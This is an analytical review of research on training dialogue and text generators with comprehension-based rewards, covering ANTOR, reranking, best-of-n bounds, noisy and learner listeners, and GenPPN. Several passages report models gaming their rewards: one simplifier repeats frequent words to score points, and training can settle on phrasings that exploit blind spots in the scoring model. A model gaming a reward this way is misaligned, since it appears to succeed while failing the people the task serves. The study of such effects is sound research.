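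White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, trained a speaker on a log-probability reward, with a small length penalty in place of a reference generator. The speaker described one of three images, and the listener had to pick it out. They call this amortising because the speaker does its reasoning about the listener during training instead of repeating it for every utterance. In colour-patch games originally played by people, a captioning model that ignored the other two patches succeeded 67 per cent of the time, while the trained speaker succeeded 94 per cent of the time. Both figures come from a separate listener model that was not used in the speaker's training.

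Another of their speakers had the same architecture but received only a 1 or a 0 for each game, depending on the listener's choice, and it never learned the colour task. The successful speaker had much more to learn from, because its training used the gradient of the listener's probability with respect to each word. ANTOR also learns from a score alone, but it avoids this problem because it first learns by imitation.

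The 94 per cent is higher than the same listener's score on people's own descriptions. White and colleagues explain that a neural listener is an imperfect substitute for a human one, so the figure shows that the speaker's skill carried over to another network, but not how well people would do with the speaker's descriptions.

### Choosing among finished sentences

A comprehension model can also help without further training of the generator. In reranking, the generator writes several candidates, the comprehension model reads each one, and the system sends the best.

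Checking a sentence by reading it back is an old idea. Neumann and van Noord (1994), in *Reversibility and Self-Monitoring in Natural Language Generation*, worried about instructions such as "Remove the folder with the system tools", which can mean using the tools to remove the folder or removing the folder that contains them. On a computer, the wrong reading could do damage. Their system used one grammar both to write and to parse. It parsed each sentence it wrote, and if it found a second reading, it compared the two grammatical structures from the top down to find where they diverged. It then rewrote only that part, and if no rewording helped, it tried again with a larger part. When the whole sentence had no unambiguous version, the system produced nothing and left the decision to the component that had chosen the message.

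This method never lets through a sentence that is ambiguous under its grammar. But a sufficiently thorough parser finds extra readings in nearly every sentence, and people don't notice most of them. Duan and White, in *That's Not What I Meant!*, therefore looked only for "vicious" ambiguities, where the intended reading is not clearly the likeliest. For each sentence from newspaper text, they took a generator's ten best versions and chose the one whose structure a parser recovered most accurately. None of the three parsers they tried significantly improved on the generator's own first choice, measured by overlap with the original sentence. The parsers made mistakes that readers would not, and the system rejected short, fluent sentences to avoid misreadings that no person would have made. ANTOR's module made the same kind of mistake with the taxi question.

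A trained ranker that combined several parsers' results with the generator's own score did help. It raised the overlap score on the test set from 86.94 to 87.64, a small but significant gain. White examined the 50 sentences whose scores rose most and the 50 whose scores fell most. The changes improved the meaning of 15 sentences in the first group and affected the meaning of only 4 in the second. One correction replaced a report based on data "provided by purchasing more than 250 executives" with one based on data from "more than 250 purchasing executives". An author made these judgements, so they are weaker evidence than a test with ordinary readers.

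In *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, Andreas and Klein (2016) had human players identify which of two cartoon scenes their speaker was describing. A captioning model proposed descriptions of the target scene without seeing the other one, and a neural listener scored how well each description singled out the target. People's success rose with the number of candidates, from 66 per cent with a single description to 75 with 10, 83 with 100 and 85 with 1,000. On a separate test set, reranking 100 candidates reached 81 per cent, against 64 for the captioning model alone. Choosing descriptions by a model's comprehension clearly improved human comprehension here.

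Andreas and Klein foresaw that the listener's score could favour sentences that "no longer bear any resemblance to human language use". Choosing sentences by that score alone gave the highest accuracy but less fluent descriptions. They therefore scored each sentence by multiplying the listener's probability, raised to the power 0.98, by the captioning model's probability for the sentence, raised to the power 0.02. A weight of 0.02 was enough to bring fluency back to the captioning model's level, 4.8 out of 5, with little loss of accuracy.

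*Pragmatically Informative Text Generation* (Shen, Fried and colleagues, 2019) used the same kind of score for a task much closer to ANTOR's, turning lists of facts about restaurants into text. Given seven facts about a coffee shop called Fitzbillies, the basic generator wrote only that the shop was family friendly and near the river. A second model tried to reconstruct the list from each of ten candidates, and the system chose the candidate with the highest L^0.4 · ρ^0.6. The chosen text also gave the price, the food and the customer rating. Across the test data, the system mentioned every type of fact more often, and overlap with human-written descriptions rose by 2.1 points. Combining two copies of the basic generator brought no such gain, so the benefit came from the reconstruction. The evaluation used only automatic measures, but a program can check for a missing price more easily than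 for a confusing sentence.

These scores are another form of the optimum given at the start of this section. Rescaling the exponents in Andreas and Klein's score, which doesn't change the ranking, gives ρ · L⁴⁹, so their weights correspond to a β of about 0.02. Shen and colleagues' weights correspond to a β of 1.5, which gives the generator much more influence. Unlike training, reranking can apply the formula only to the candidates it has.

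### How far selection can go

That limit has a precise form when the candidates are random draws from the reference generator and the system picks the one with the highest reward, a method known as best-of-n. The KL divergence between its output and the reference generator is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

Many papers had used this expression as the exact value until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model produces one of two outputs with equal probability. The best-of-n result can't be further than log 2, or about 0.69, from the original however many draws the model makes, but the expression grows without limit. The expression is accurate when the possible sentences are so varied that the same one rarely comes up twice.

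Selection can make a sentence at most n times as likely as it was, because the sentence has to appear among the n draws to win. The table shows this for the odd wording with a probability of 0.0001, which wins whenever it appears.

| Candidates | Upper bound on KL divergence | Odd wording's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% |

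Picking the best candidate would take about 11,600 candidates per reply to match the 69 per cent that the trained optimum gives it at a β of 0.1. The bound is also loose here, since the actual divergence with 1,000 candidates is only about 0.56. Most sets of 1,000 candidates contain only ordinary wordings, which all have the same reward.

Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n selection did better than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when both had moved equally far from the reference generator. The case for training therefore depends on how much computation the trained generator saves in use and on the wordings it can produce.

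### What each method costs

A reranker with 100 candidates generates 100 sentences for each reply and runs the comprehension model on every one. After about 600 replies, it has processed as many sentences as ANTOR did in its whole training run. Training also takes computation to update the parameters, so the reranker's total computation overtakes it somewhat later, but a busy booking line would soon reach that point. The caller also has to wait while the system compares candidates. Duan and White considered their method suitable mainly for offline work, such as writing reports. A trained generator writes one sentence and doesn't need the comprehension model after training.

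Reranking is easier to adapt, though. If the line becomes noisier or the caller turns out to be a child, the system can switch to another comprehension model at once, whereas ANTOR needs a new training run for each kind of listener.

Andreas and Klein tried to combine the advantages by training a speaker to imitate the descriptions that their reranker had chosen. It reached only 69 per cent with human players, against 83 for the reranker and 66 for the plain captioning model. When the two scenes differed in just one object, it did worse than the captioning model, with 44 per cent against 50. Andreas and Klein suggest that the network may have been too shallow, or that the randomly paired training scenes were too easy to tell apart for it to learn much from them. Others have still trained their generators. Beirami and colleagues mention that the developers of Llama 2, a language model from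 2023, trained it further on best-of-n outputs, and White and colleagues trained their speaker to be informative by using the listener's score directly.

Training can also find wordings that selection would almost never reach. A reranker draws every candidate from the same reference generator, while training samples each round from the generator's latest version. Once an unusual word has become more likely, the next round contains more sentences with that word, and some may depart further from the clerks' habits and score higher still. A caller on a bad line may need a phrasing that no clerk ever used, and 60 rounds of training are much more likely to find it than a choice among ten candidates. They are also much more likely to find a phrasing that scores well because of a blind spot in the understanding model, and they can make that phrasing the system's standard reply.

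## What did the generator learn from noisy and low-vocabulary listeners?

Ohashi and Higashinaka first tested a clean condition, in which the NLU module received the generator's sentences unchanged. They compared ANTOR with its reference generator and with two other generators trained only by imitation. These were SC-LSTM, a recurrent network, and SC-GPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on many other task-oriented dialogues before MultiWOZ.

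| Generator | Accuracy with MILU | Accuracy with BERT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-LSTM | 74.0 | 73.6 | 25.3 |
| SC-GPT | 77.3 | 78.3 | 29.9 |
| Reference generator | 79.5 | 79.7 | 29.9 |
| ANTOR | 86.7 | 87.8 | 27.5 |

BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a human-written one, here the clerk's sentence for the same act. Reinforcement learning removed 35 to 40 per cent of the reference generator's shortfall in accuracy, and BLEU fell by 2.4 points. Ohashi and Higashinaka attribute the fall to the generator moving away from the clerks' sentences to suit the module. BLEU can't distinguish good paraphrases from odd ones, because both share fewer word sequences with the clerks' sentences.

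Some messages gained far more than others. These are the five combinations of intent and slot whose recognition by BERT improved most:

| Message | Times in test data | Recognised before (%) | Recognised after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a taxi's departure point | 142 | 14.5 | 90.4 |
| Number of people in an offer to book a train | 6 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
| Postcode of a recommended hotel | 12 | 14.3 | 80.0 |
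| Price of a recommended restaurant | 49 | 20.8 | 84.0 |
| No hotel available | 32 | 23.5 | 86.7 |

The first row includes the taxi question that ANTOR reworded with "be picked up", and the fourth includes the Charlie Chan recommendation. In both cases, the new wording gave a cue to the domain or purpose that a caller would normally get from the conversation.

Most of the overall improvement came from smaller changes across many other messages rather than from these large gains. The five rows add up to about 170 more recognised triples, in test data with at least 7,372 triples. That accounts for at most about 2 points of the 7-point rise in F1.

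### A bad line

To simulate noise, Ohashi and Higashinaka used Google's speech synthesiser to convert all 56,750 system utterances in the training data to speech. They mixed each recording with a random background sound from a collection of 2,000, which includes natural soundscapes and urban noise, then transcribed the result with Google's speech recogniser. They did this at four signal-to-noise ratios. At 0 decibels (dB), the speech and the noise are equally powerful. The speech is ten times as powerful as the noise at 10 dB and a hundred times as powerful at 20 dB.

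A program then aligned each transcript with the original sentence and counted how often the recogniser had written word v where the sentence had word w. This count, M(w, v), also covers words that the recogniser dropped, with a special symbol in place of v. During training, the simulation replaces each word of the generator's sentence at random, with probability

P(v | w) = M(w, v) / Σ M(w, v′)

where the sum runs over everything the recogniser ever wrote for w, including w itself. Suppose it heard "centre" 1,000 times and wrote "centre" 900 times, "enter" 60 times and nothing 40 times. The NLU module then receives "enter" in 6 per cent of cases and no word at all in 4 per cent. Training needs no further audio, which keeps it fast.

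The table shows the results for the reference generator and ANTOR. The word error rate is the share of words that the simulation garbled.

| Noise level | Module | Accuracy, reference | Accuracy, ANTOR | Word error rate, reference | Word error rate, ANTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | MILU | 48.2 | 51.9 | 28.2 | 26.8 |
| 5 dB | MILU | 52.8 | 56.9 | 19.2 | 18.5 |
| 10 dB | MILU | 54.9 | 59.9 | 16.0 | 14.8 |
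| 20 dB | MILU | 56.0 | 60.9 | 14.3 | 13.7 |
| 0 dB | BERT | 48.7 | 54.2 | 28.3 | 28.0 |
| 5 dB | BERT | 53.5 | 58.8 | 19.3 | 18.7 |
| 10 dB | BERT | 55.6 | 60.8 | 16.1 | 15.9 |
| 20 dB | BERT | 56.5 | 61.9 | 14.1 | 13.7 |

ANTOR beat its reference generator in every row of the results table. Ohashi and Higashinaka conclude that it learned to prefer words less likely to be confused. Their results only weakly support this, because the word error rate barely changed. With BERT at 0 dB, the error rate fell by 0.3 points while accuracy rose by 5.5.

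The reference generator's results suggest roughly how much accuracy rises when word error rate falls. From 0 to 5 dB, its word error rate with BERT fell by 9 points and its accuracy rose by 4.8, or about half a point of accuracy for each point of word error. At that rate, ANTOR's 0.3-point fall in word error rate would raise accuracy by less than 0.2 points. With MILU at 0 dB, word error rate fell by 1.4 points, which would account for about 0.7 of the 3.7-point gain in accuracy.

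Results for the other two generators support the same conclusion. With BERT, both SC-LSTM and SC-GPT had lower word error rates than ANTOR at every noise level, although neither was trained for noise. ANTOR was still 5 to 9 points more accurate, so its advantage over them must come from something other than using words that are less affected by noise on average.

The average word error rate could hide some adaptation, though. In the restaurant sentence, the caller loses nothing if the simulation garbles "there are", but the message fails if it garbles "21". A generator that learned to protect the important words rather than the others would raise accuracy without changing the word error rate. Separate error rates for the words that carry intents and values would show whether this happened, but the published figures cover all words together.

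The simulation also contains less noise than its name suggests. At 20 dB, where the background is faint, the recogniser's transcripts still had a word error rate of 19.9 per cent, compared with 30.4 at 0 dB. Words that nobody had said accounted for about 9 points of this at every noise level (8.5 at 0 dB), so noise can't have caused them. Some may be differences in spelling, such as a postcode split into several pieces. The confusion counts exclude these insertions but include the recogniser's other errors on nearly clean speech. The reference generator's accuracy with BERT fell 23 points between the clean condition and 20 dB, and only another 8 between 20 dB and 0 dB. A generator trained in this simulation therefore adapts largely to the errors that one recogniser makes even when there is little noise.

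Replacing words one at a time is a further simplification. *Abstractive Headline Generation for Spoken Content by Attentive Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) uses the same formula and describes it as "simplified" and "context-independent". *Investigation of Error Simulation Techniques for Learning Dialog Policies* (2019) and *Data Augmentation for Training Dialog Models Robust to Speech Recognition Errors* (2020), both cited by Ohashi and Higashinaka, instead count confusions between sequences of words, which can cover errors such as "for two" becoming "forty". The 2019 method also reproduces insertions at about their natural rate. In ANTOR's simulation, "two" is equally likely to be misrecognized whatever words are next to it, so the generator can't learn to separate words that run together when spoken.

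Learning to choose among single words is still sensible. *Exploring the Potential of Lexical Paraphrases for Mitigating Noise-Induced Comprehension Errors* (Chingacham, Demberg and Klakow, 2021) found that picking the synonym less likely to be misheard improved people's comprehension by 21 per cent at 0 dB. *A Data-Driven Investigation of Noise-Adaptive Utterance Generation with Linguistic Modification* (Chingacham, Demberg and Klakow, 2022) traced differences in intelligibility between whole paraphrases mainly to sounds that survive the noise. ANTOR had room to improve in this way, but its word error rates suggest that it improved mostly in other ways.

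### A listener with few words

The other simulated user is a learner of English. The Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR) grades language ability from A1 (beginner) to C2 (near-native). Ohashi and Higashinaka used a version of its word lists for Japanese learners, which stops at B2. For each level, they removed every utterance from the NLU module's training data that contained any word above that level, ignoring very common words such as "the". They expected a module trained on the remaining utterances to understand only the words on the list.

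| Listener's level | Training utterances | MILU accuracy, reference → ANTOR | BERT accuracy, reference → ANTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 11,190 | 48.4 → 54.7 | 65.3 → 83.0 |
| Up to A2 | 15,538 | 57.7 → 63.5 | 74.9 → 85.7 |
| Up to B1 | 24,311 | 66.0 → 72.5 | 79.1 → 87.8 |
| Up to B2 | 28,999 | 68.6 → 75.0 | 78.2 → 87.7 |
| All words | 56,750 | 79.5 → 86.7 | 79.7 → 87.8 |

The largest gain in any of the experiments was 17.7 points, with BERT at A1. Part of it reflects an unusually weak starting point, since SC-GPT scored higher (70.3) with the same module, but ANTOR also beat SC-GPT by almost 13 points.

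If the generator had achieved this by switching to easier words, its vocabulary should show it. Ohashi and Higashinaka counted the share of its words that were within the listener's level, leaving out very common words and proper nouns:

| Level | Reference generator (%) | ANTOR with MILU (%) | ANTOR with BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 64.8 | 68.1 | 67.0 |
| Up to A2 | 77.2 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| Up to B1 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
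| Up to B2 | 90.3 | 91.0 | 91.0 |

The words got easier in every case, but only slightly. At A1, the generator trained with BERT increased its use of beginners' words by 2.2 points and gained 17.7 points of accuracy. The one trained with MILU increased its use of them by 3.3 points but gained only 6.3 points of accuracy. Easier vocabulary therefore can't be the main reason for BERT's large gain.

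A third of the words that ANTOR used with the BERT beginner were still above A1, yet the module reached an accuracy of 83 per cent, which casts doubt on how much of a beginner it was. BERT was pretrained on general English, so removing a word from the training dialogues doesn't remove it from the model. MILU, which lacks that pretraining, is almost as accurate as BERT on the reference generator's sentences when both train on all the data, but 17 points behind when both train on A1 vocabulary.

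*Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (2023), a later study that cites ANTOR, avoids this problem. Its speaker describes one of six images to a listener that knows only one kind of scene, such as food or indoor scenes. The listeners learned everything from scratch, including word meanings, so that they would have no outside knowledge. When tested on descriptions written by people, they chose the right image 83 per cent of the time within their own domain and 19 per cent of the time outside it, close to the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

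ANTOR's beginner listeners also had fewer training examples, as well as smaller vocabularies. The A1 module trained on 11,190 utterances, a fifth of the full set, so it would have been a worse listener even if the removed utterances had been chosen at random. Ohashi and Higashinaka did not report results for a module trained on 11,190 random utterances, which would show how much of the handicap, and of ANTOR's gain, comes from having fewer examples alone.

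The filter probably also changed the mix of messages, because a long sentence has more chances to contain a difficult word. If each content word had an 82 per cent chance of being on the list, 45 per cent of sentences with four content words would pass the filter, but only 4 per cent of those with sixteen. The filtered data would then contain few of the long sentences that give a name, a price and a postcode together. The description of the filter includes no exception for proper names, so it may also have removed sentences that name a restaurant, even though a human beginner who doesn't know the word "moderate" can usually tell that "Charlie Chan" is a name.

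Real learners know some words above their level. *Trans-EnV* (2025), a framework for testing language models on different varieties of English, analyses texts graded by CEFR level. In at least 90 per cent of the texts at levels A and B, up to 15 per cent of the words came from higher levels. The framework therefore allows that share when it imitates learners' English, whereas ANTOR's filter removed any sentence with even one higher-level word.

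### The condition or the module?

With BERT, ANTOR gained 8.1 points of accuracy when the listener had no handicap. That gain can only come from the generator adapting to the language understanding module. In noise, the gains were between 5.2 and 5.5 points, so the same adaptation could account for all of them. The comparison is rough, because noise also makes some messages unrecoverable however they are worded. Still, if the generator were learning to cope with noise, the gain would probably grow as the noise got louder. Instead, it stays roughly constant with BERT and is smallest at 0 dB with MILU.

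The A1 listener built on BERT is the exception. Its gain was 9.6 points larger than the clean one, so the generator may have adapted to the limited vocabulary, though some of the difference may come from adapting to a module that had too few training examples. With MILU, the A1 gain was slightly smaller than the clean one.

Two tests would give a better answer. One is to score sentences from the generator trained in the clean condition with the noisy or beginner listener. If it does as well as the generator trained for that listener, training for that listener added nothing. The other is to use MILU to score the generator trained with BERT, and BERT to score the one trained with MILU. Ohashi and Higashinaka report neither test, though both could be run with the existing generators and modules, without any new training.

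*Speaking the Language of Your Listener* makes the first kind of comparison. Its speaker uses a second model to predict how the listener will react to a planned description, and changes the description if the predicted reaction is wrong. One version predicts the reaction of a general listener that knows as much as the speaker, and another predicts the reaction of the particular listener, whose knowledge is limited.

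| Speaker adapts to | Success in the listener's domain (%) | Success outside it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 52.3 | 19.1 |
| A general listener | 65.1 | 19.1 |
| The particular listener | 71.8 | 26.7 |

The experiment measured adaptation to a limited listener separately from general clarity. Within the listener's own domain, about two thirds of the improvement came from being clearer to any listener. Outside it, all of the improvement came from adapting to this particular listener. The adapted descriptions would not always help a person, however. For a picture of a salad, the speaker produced "must bookshelves in the salad?" for a listener trained only on indoor scenes.

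The published examples of ANTOR's sentences all come from the clean condition. Ohashi and Higashinaka report similar behaviour with noise and at the lower vocabulary levels, which fits the idea that the generator was mostly correcting the same misreadings in every condition. They left for future work whether ANTOR's wording helps people, who would not share BERT's difficulties.

### Scoring the sound and the words directly

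Later researchers have often included the listener's difficulty in the score. For noise, Chingacham and colleagues turned to a method that works on audio after their attempts at prompting GPT-3.5 failed. The model writes six paraphrases and a synthesiser speaks each one. A program then adds the babble of voices, measures how much of the speech signal's shape survives, and keeps the paraphrase with the best result. This raised the intelligibility score by 8.4 per cent compared with a single paraphrase. Doubling the number of candidates to 12 added only another 1.6 per cent and moved the meaning slightly further from the original. The method later helped human listeners with the sentences whose scores had improved most, but did not help significantly with a random selection.

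This score is based on how a whole sentence sounds in a particular noise, so it represents a bad phone line more closely than ANTOR's word counts do. But a sentence can be easy to hear and still fail to convey the message, so the score would need a separate check on meaning. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids that risk by changing only how the text is spoken. Its method generates several spoken versions of the same text and trains the system to prefer those that a speech recogniser transcribes with fewer errors.

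Li, Arase and Crespi (2025), in *Aligning Sentence Simplification with ESL Learner's Proficiency for Language Acquisition*, used PPO to train a language model to simplify sentences for learners of English. Their first reward gave one point for each word on the list for the learner's level and 1.5 for each phrase. The model soon exploited this by repeating the same few frequent words. They then reduced the reward for any word that made up too large a share of the matches, and added a second model's judgement of the whole sentence's level to the reward. Three graduate students of linguistics judged that 83 per cent of the sentences written for level A matched that level and that 76 per cent kept the original meaning, which the reward did not measure.

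Rewarding a generator for simplicity can make it drop a lot of meaning at the lowest language level. Mustakova and Sorokin (2026), in *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on pairs of better and worse simplifications, which a second model had chosen by estimated difficulty. At A1, the share of words outside the official list fell by 29.6 per cent. But human judges gave these texts only about 3.5 out of 5 for preserving the content, compared with more than 4.7 at A2 and B1. In one A1 text, the 500 photographs that researchers had taken became "many". A comprehension reward like ANTOR's would have penalised this loss, because the number would have been one of the intended triples.

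Mustakova and Sorokin used the same difficulty model for both training and automatic evaluation, and they warn that some of the improvement may come from the generator adapting to that model. The model placed every A1 text at the right level, but a human annotator who checked the grammar of a small sample found that the A1 versions of science texts were on average 0.6 levels too difficult.

In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) had six students of Japanese, most of them beginners, talk to four versions of their chatbot and mark every word they didn't understand. When the chatbot was given a simple instruction to speak at the student's level, the students understood 39.4 per cent of its turns. A more detailed prompt raised this to 58.3 per cent, as did choosing among five candidate replies. The best version used a small model to adjust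 the probability of each next word according to how difficult the sentence was likely to become, and the students understood 83.3 per cent of its turns.

The proportion of unknown words fell from 17.2 per cent with the simple instruction to 8.0 per cent with the best version, and students were much more likely to be lost after turns with more unknown words. Six students are too few for precise figures, but the change in vocabulary was large. ANTOR's generator for the BERT beginner reduced the share of words above A1 only from 35 to 33 per cent. The two measures differ, since a learner may know a word above their level, but a reduction this small would probably make little difference to a human beginner.

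## Does being understood sentence by sentence make a dialogue succeed?

Booking a table or a train ticket takes several turns of dialogue. In *Enhancing Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Generative Post-processing Networks*, Ohashi and Higashinaka (2023) put ANTOR's generator and three others into a complete booking system. They had each version talk to a user simulator, a program that plays the caller through a whole dialogue.

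The simulator comes with ConvLab-2 and has three parts. A BERT-based NLU module interprets the system's sentence, hand-written rules determine what the simulated user does next, and templates word the reply. The rules follow an agenda that starts from a random goal, such as finding a Japanese restaurant in the centre and getting its address and phone number.

In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), such a dialogue succeeds only if the caller receives every piece of information in the goal and the place offered meets every condition, all within 20 turns. The scoring program uses the acts that the simulator's own NLU module extracted. If the system gives a phone number and the module misses it, the program treats the number as never given, so even task success depends partly on a language understanding model.

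| Generator | Dialogue-act F1 | Task success (%) | Requested information received (%) | Correct bookings (%) | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written templates | 71.73 | 77.25 | 89.13 | 83.91 | 7.67 |
| SC-LSTM | 60.56 | 54.00 | 72.48 | 67.69 | 11.65 |
| SC-GPT | 71.53 | 64.94 | 88.51 | 56.94 | 7.80 |
| ANTOR | 81.17 | 72.36 | 85.99 | 76.81 | 7.47 |

ANTOR, which the 2023 paper lists as "GPT-2 + RL", beat the templates by more than 9 points on recovering dialogue acts but lost to them by almost 5 points on task success. Each system held 1,024 dialogues, and the gap in success is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The templates and SC-GPT had nearly identical F1 scores, but the templates succeeded in 12 per cent more of the dialogues.

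### How the templates could win

F1 weights every triple equally, but success depends on the few that the caller needs. In one dialogue from the 2023 paper, a caller asked for the address and phone number of a restaurant called Kymmoy, and the policy module wrongly added those of a tourist attraction, so the intended act had four triples. A sentence with only the restaurant's details conveys two of the four and scores 0.67. A sentence that omits only the restaurant's phone number conveys three and scores 0.86, but the caller has to ask again.

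The templates' lower F1 may also come partly from harmless extra triples. If a template makes the module predict a triple that nobody intended, F1 falls, but success depends only on whether the requested information arrived and the place was right. The templates did better than ANTOR on both. However, the published scores do not separate extra triples from omitted ones.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, it also matters how errors are spread across dialogues. Suppose two generators each lose 30 essential triples over 100 dialogues, and callers never get a second chance. A generator that loses at most one triple per dialogue fails in 30 dialogues, while one that loses three in each failed dialogue fails in only 10, even though both have the same F1.

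Finally, ANTOR was trained on acts chosen by human clerks, but in this system hand-written rules choose them. Its F1 with a BERT module was 90.7 per cent on acts from the corpus and 81.2 per cent in this system. The two tests may have used different copies of the module, so the change in acts may not explain the whole drop.

Takanobu and colleagues had found a similar mismatch with state trackers. TRADE got the caller's full list of requirements right in 48.6 per cent of turns and SUMBT in 46.7 per cent, but the system with SUMBT completed 27.8 per cent of its tasks and the one with TRADE only 22.4 per cent. They also compared generators, keeping all other modules the same. A system that retrieved human-written sentences from the corpus succeeded in 80.9 per cent of dialogues, and one that used SC-LSTM succeeded in 43.0 per cent.

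### Weighting a message by the outcome

Ohashi and Higashinaka kept the comprehension reward but gave more weight to the messages on which success seems to depend. They built on their paper from the previous year, *Post-processing Networks* (2022), which left a system's modules unchanged and added a small neural network after each of the first three, for understanding, state tracking and policy. Each network could add labels to its module's output or remove them, for example by restoring a dialogue act that the policy had left out. Ohashi and Higashinaka trained these networks with reinforcement learning, giving 40 points for a successful dialogue and deducting 1 point per turn.

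Adding and removing labels doesn't work for sentences, so for the generator they used a language model that rewrites text. They call it a generative post-processing network, or GenPPN. The model was Stanford Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and they adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Training works like this:

1. The policy module chooses an act a, and the system's ordinary generator writes a sentence for it.
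2. GenPPN receives the act, the sentence and the last exchange, with an instruction to rephrase the sentence so that the customer can understand it, or to repeat it if it needs no change.
3. The simulator's NLU module extracts an act a′ from the new sentence, and the simulator replies on the basis of a′.
4. When the dialogue ends, the program stores a and a′ for every turn, together with whether the dialogue succeeded.
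5. From all the stored turns, it calculates how closely the understanding of each kind of message goes with success.
6. It uses these figures as weights in the reward for each sentence, subtracts a KL penalty, and updates GenPPN by PPO.

One round covers 512 turns, or about 50 dialogues, and a full run has 200 rounds. GenPPN needs only the dialogue act and the finished sentence, so it can process the output of any generator, including templates, which have nothing to train.

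The weight in step 5 is the dialogue act contribution. For each pair of intent I and slot s, the program counts how often the simulator understood it (U) or missed it (M), in dialogues that succeeded (+) or failed (−). The contribution is

c(I, s) = (U₊ + M₋) / (U₊ + U₋ + M₊ + M₋)

Suppose the system has tried to give a hotel's phone number 100 times:

| | Dialogue succeeded | Dialogue failed |
|---|---|---|
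| Number understood | 60 | 10 |
| Number missed | 5 | 25 |

The simulator understood the sentence and the dialogue succeeded 60 times, and it missed the sentence and the dialogue failed 25 times, so c is 85/100, or 0.85. An offer of further help, however, might make no difference to the outcome. If the simulator understands the offer in 80 of 100 dialogues, and 65 per cent of dialogues succeed either way, then 52 succeed and 28 fail when it understands, and 13 succeed and 7 fail when it doesn't. That makes c (52 + 7)/100, or 0.59.

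However, the contribution depends on how often the simulator already understands an offer, as well as on the offer's importance. The same useless offer would have a c of 0.65 if the simulator always understood it and 0.35 if it never did. The contribution also reflects coincidences. A booking reference comes up only in dialogues that reached a booking, so it will tend to go with success whether or not the caller needs it.

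### What the new reward ignores

Each intended triple earns c if the simulator recovers it and loses c if the simulator misses it. Ohashi and Higashinaka tried two ways of combining these values into one reward. They either took the mean or kept only the value furthest from zero. For a sentence that has to give the phone number and offer further help, the results compare with plain F1 as follows:

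| What the simulator recovers | F1 | Mean | Furthest from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| The phone number only | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| The offer only | 0.67 | −0.13 | −0.85 |
| Both, plus a price that nobody intended | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

F1 is the same for the second and third rows, but both versions of the new reward favour the phone number. If the reward keeps only the value furthest from zero, leaving out the offer does not lower it.

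The last row shows a weakness in GenPPN's reward. The reward covers only triples in the intended act, so it penalizes content that the simulator missed but not content that it understood and the system never intended. ANTOR's reward would have fallen because of the false price. GenPPN's reward is also the same whether the caller hears 20 restaurants instead of 21 or no number at all, while ANTOR's differs. A false price may lead the caller to the wrong hotel and make the dialogue fail, but that failure only changes the weights of messages the system did intend, so it never directly penalizes the false price.

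In the Kymmoy dialogue, SC-LSTM produced only "Their address is", because its training data contained no act that mixed a restaurant with an attraction. GenPPN rewrote this to give only the restaurant's details, and the task succeeded. Ohashi and Higashinaka think GenPPN inferred from the conversation that the caller had not asked about the attraction. Leaving out the attraction corrected a mistake by the policy module, but it also means that GenPPN was choosing what to tell the caller as well as how to word it.

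### Which part of the reward did the work?

GenPPN significantly raised task success with all four generators when the reward kept only the value furthest from zero. SC-LSTM gained the most, rising from 54.00 to 72.95 per cent. With SC-GPT, success rose from 64.94 to 73.34 per cent, although F1 rose only from 71.53 to 73.72. Correct bookings rose by almost 24 points, so GenPPN seems to have learned which few messages were keeping the dialogues from succeeding.

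Ohashi and Higashinaka also trained GenPPN with parts of the reward removed. One version used plain F1 for each sentence, without the outcome. Another gave every sentence in a dialogue the same reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, without checking what the simulator understood. The table gives task success, with dialogue-act F1 in brackets:

| Original generator | No rewriting | Reward: F1 only | Reward: outcome only | Reward: both |
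|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 77.25 (71.73) | 77.15 (76.89) | 71.09 (63.68) | 78.91 (78.23) |
| SC-LSTM | 54.00 (60.56) | 59.47 (76.00) | 63.67 (62.69) | 72.95 (79.08) |
| ANTOR | 72.36 (81.17) | 72.56 (80.63) | 72.85 (71.15) | 75.20 (80.08) |

The templates are the best test of whether being understood sentence by sentence is enough. Training on F1 alone raised their F1 by 5 points but did not change task success. For SC-LSTM, which often produced broken sentences, the same reward raised F1 by 15 points and task success by 5.5. A comprehension reward can apparently help a system that callers often fail to understand, but it helps much less when the system's sentences already convey what matters.

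Removing the outcome from the reward cut SC-LSTM's success rate from 72.95 to 59.47 per cent, but the drop was much smaller for the templates (1.8 points) and for ANTOR (2.6 points).

That comparison also changes more than whether the reward uses the outcome, because plain F1 averages over all the triples and penalises extra ones. When GenPPN averaged the outcome weights, SC-LSTM reached only 60.64 per cent, barely more than with plain F1. Most of the 13.5-point difference therefore appeared only when the reward also focused on the most heavily weighted message. The weights were still needed to identify that message.

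GenPPN learned poorly when it was rewarded only for the outcome of the dialogue. If a dialogue of eight turns fails because of one bad sentence, the seven good ones also get a reward of zero, and the model needs many dialogues to learn which sentence caused the failure. With the templates, GenPPN trained this way did worse than no rewriting at all.

The weights also needed updating as the generator changed. When Ohashi and Higashinaka calculated them once, from 1,000 dialogues held before training, and then froze them, the success rate was 62.11 per cent with SC-LSTM and 67.68 per cent with ANTOR. Without any rewriting, ANTOR's rate was higher, at 72.36 per cent.

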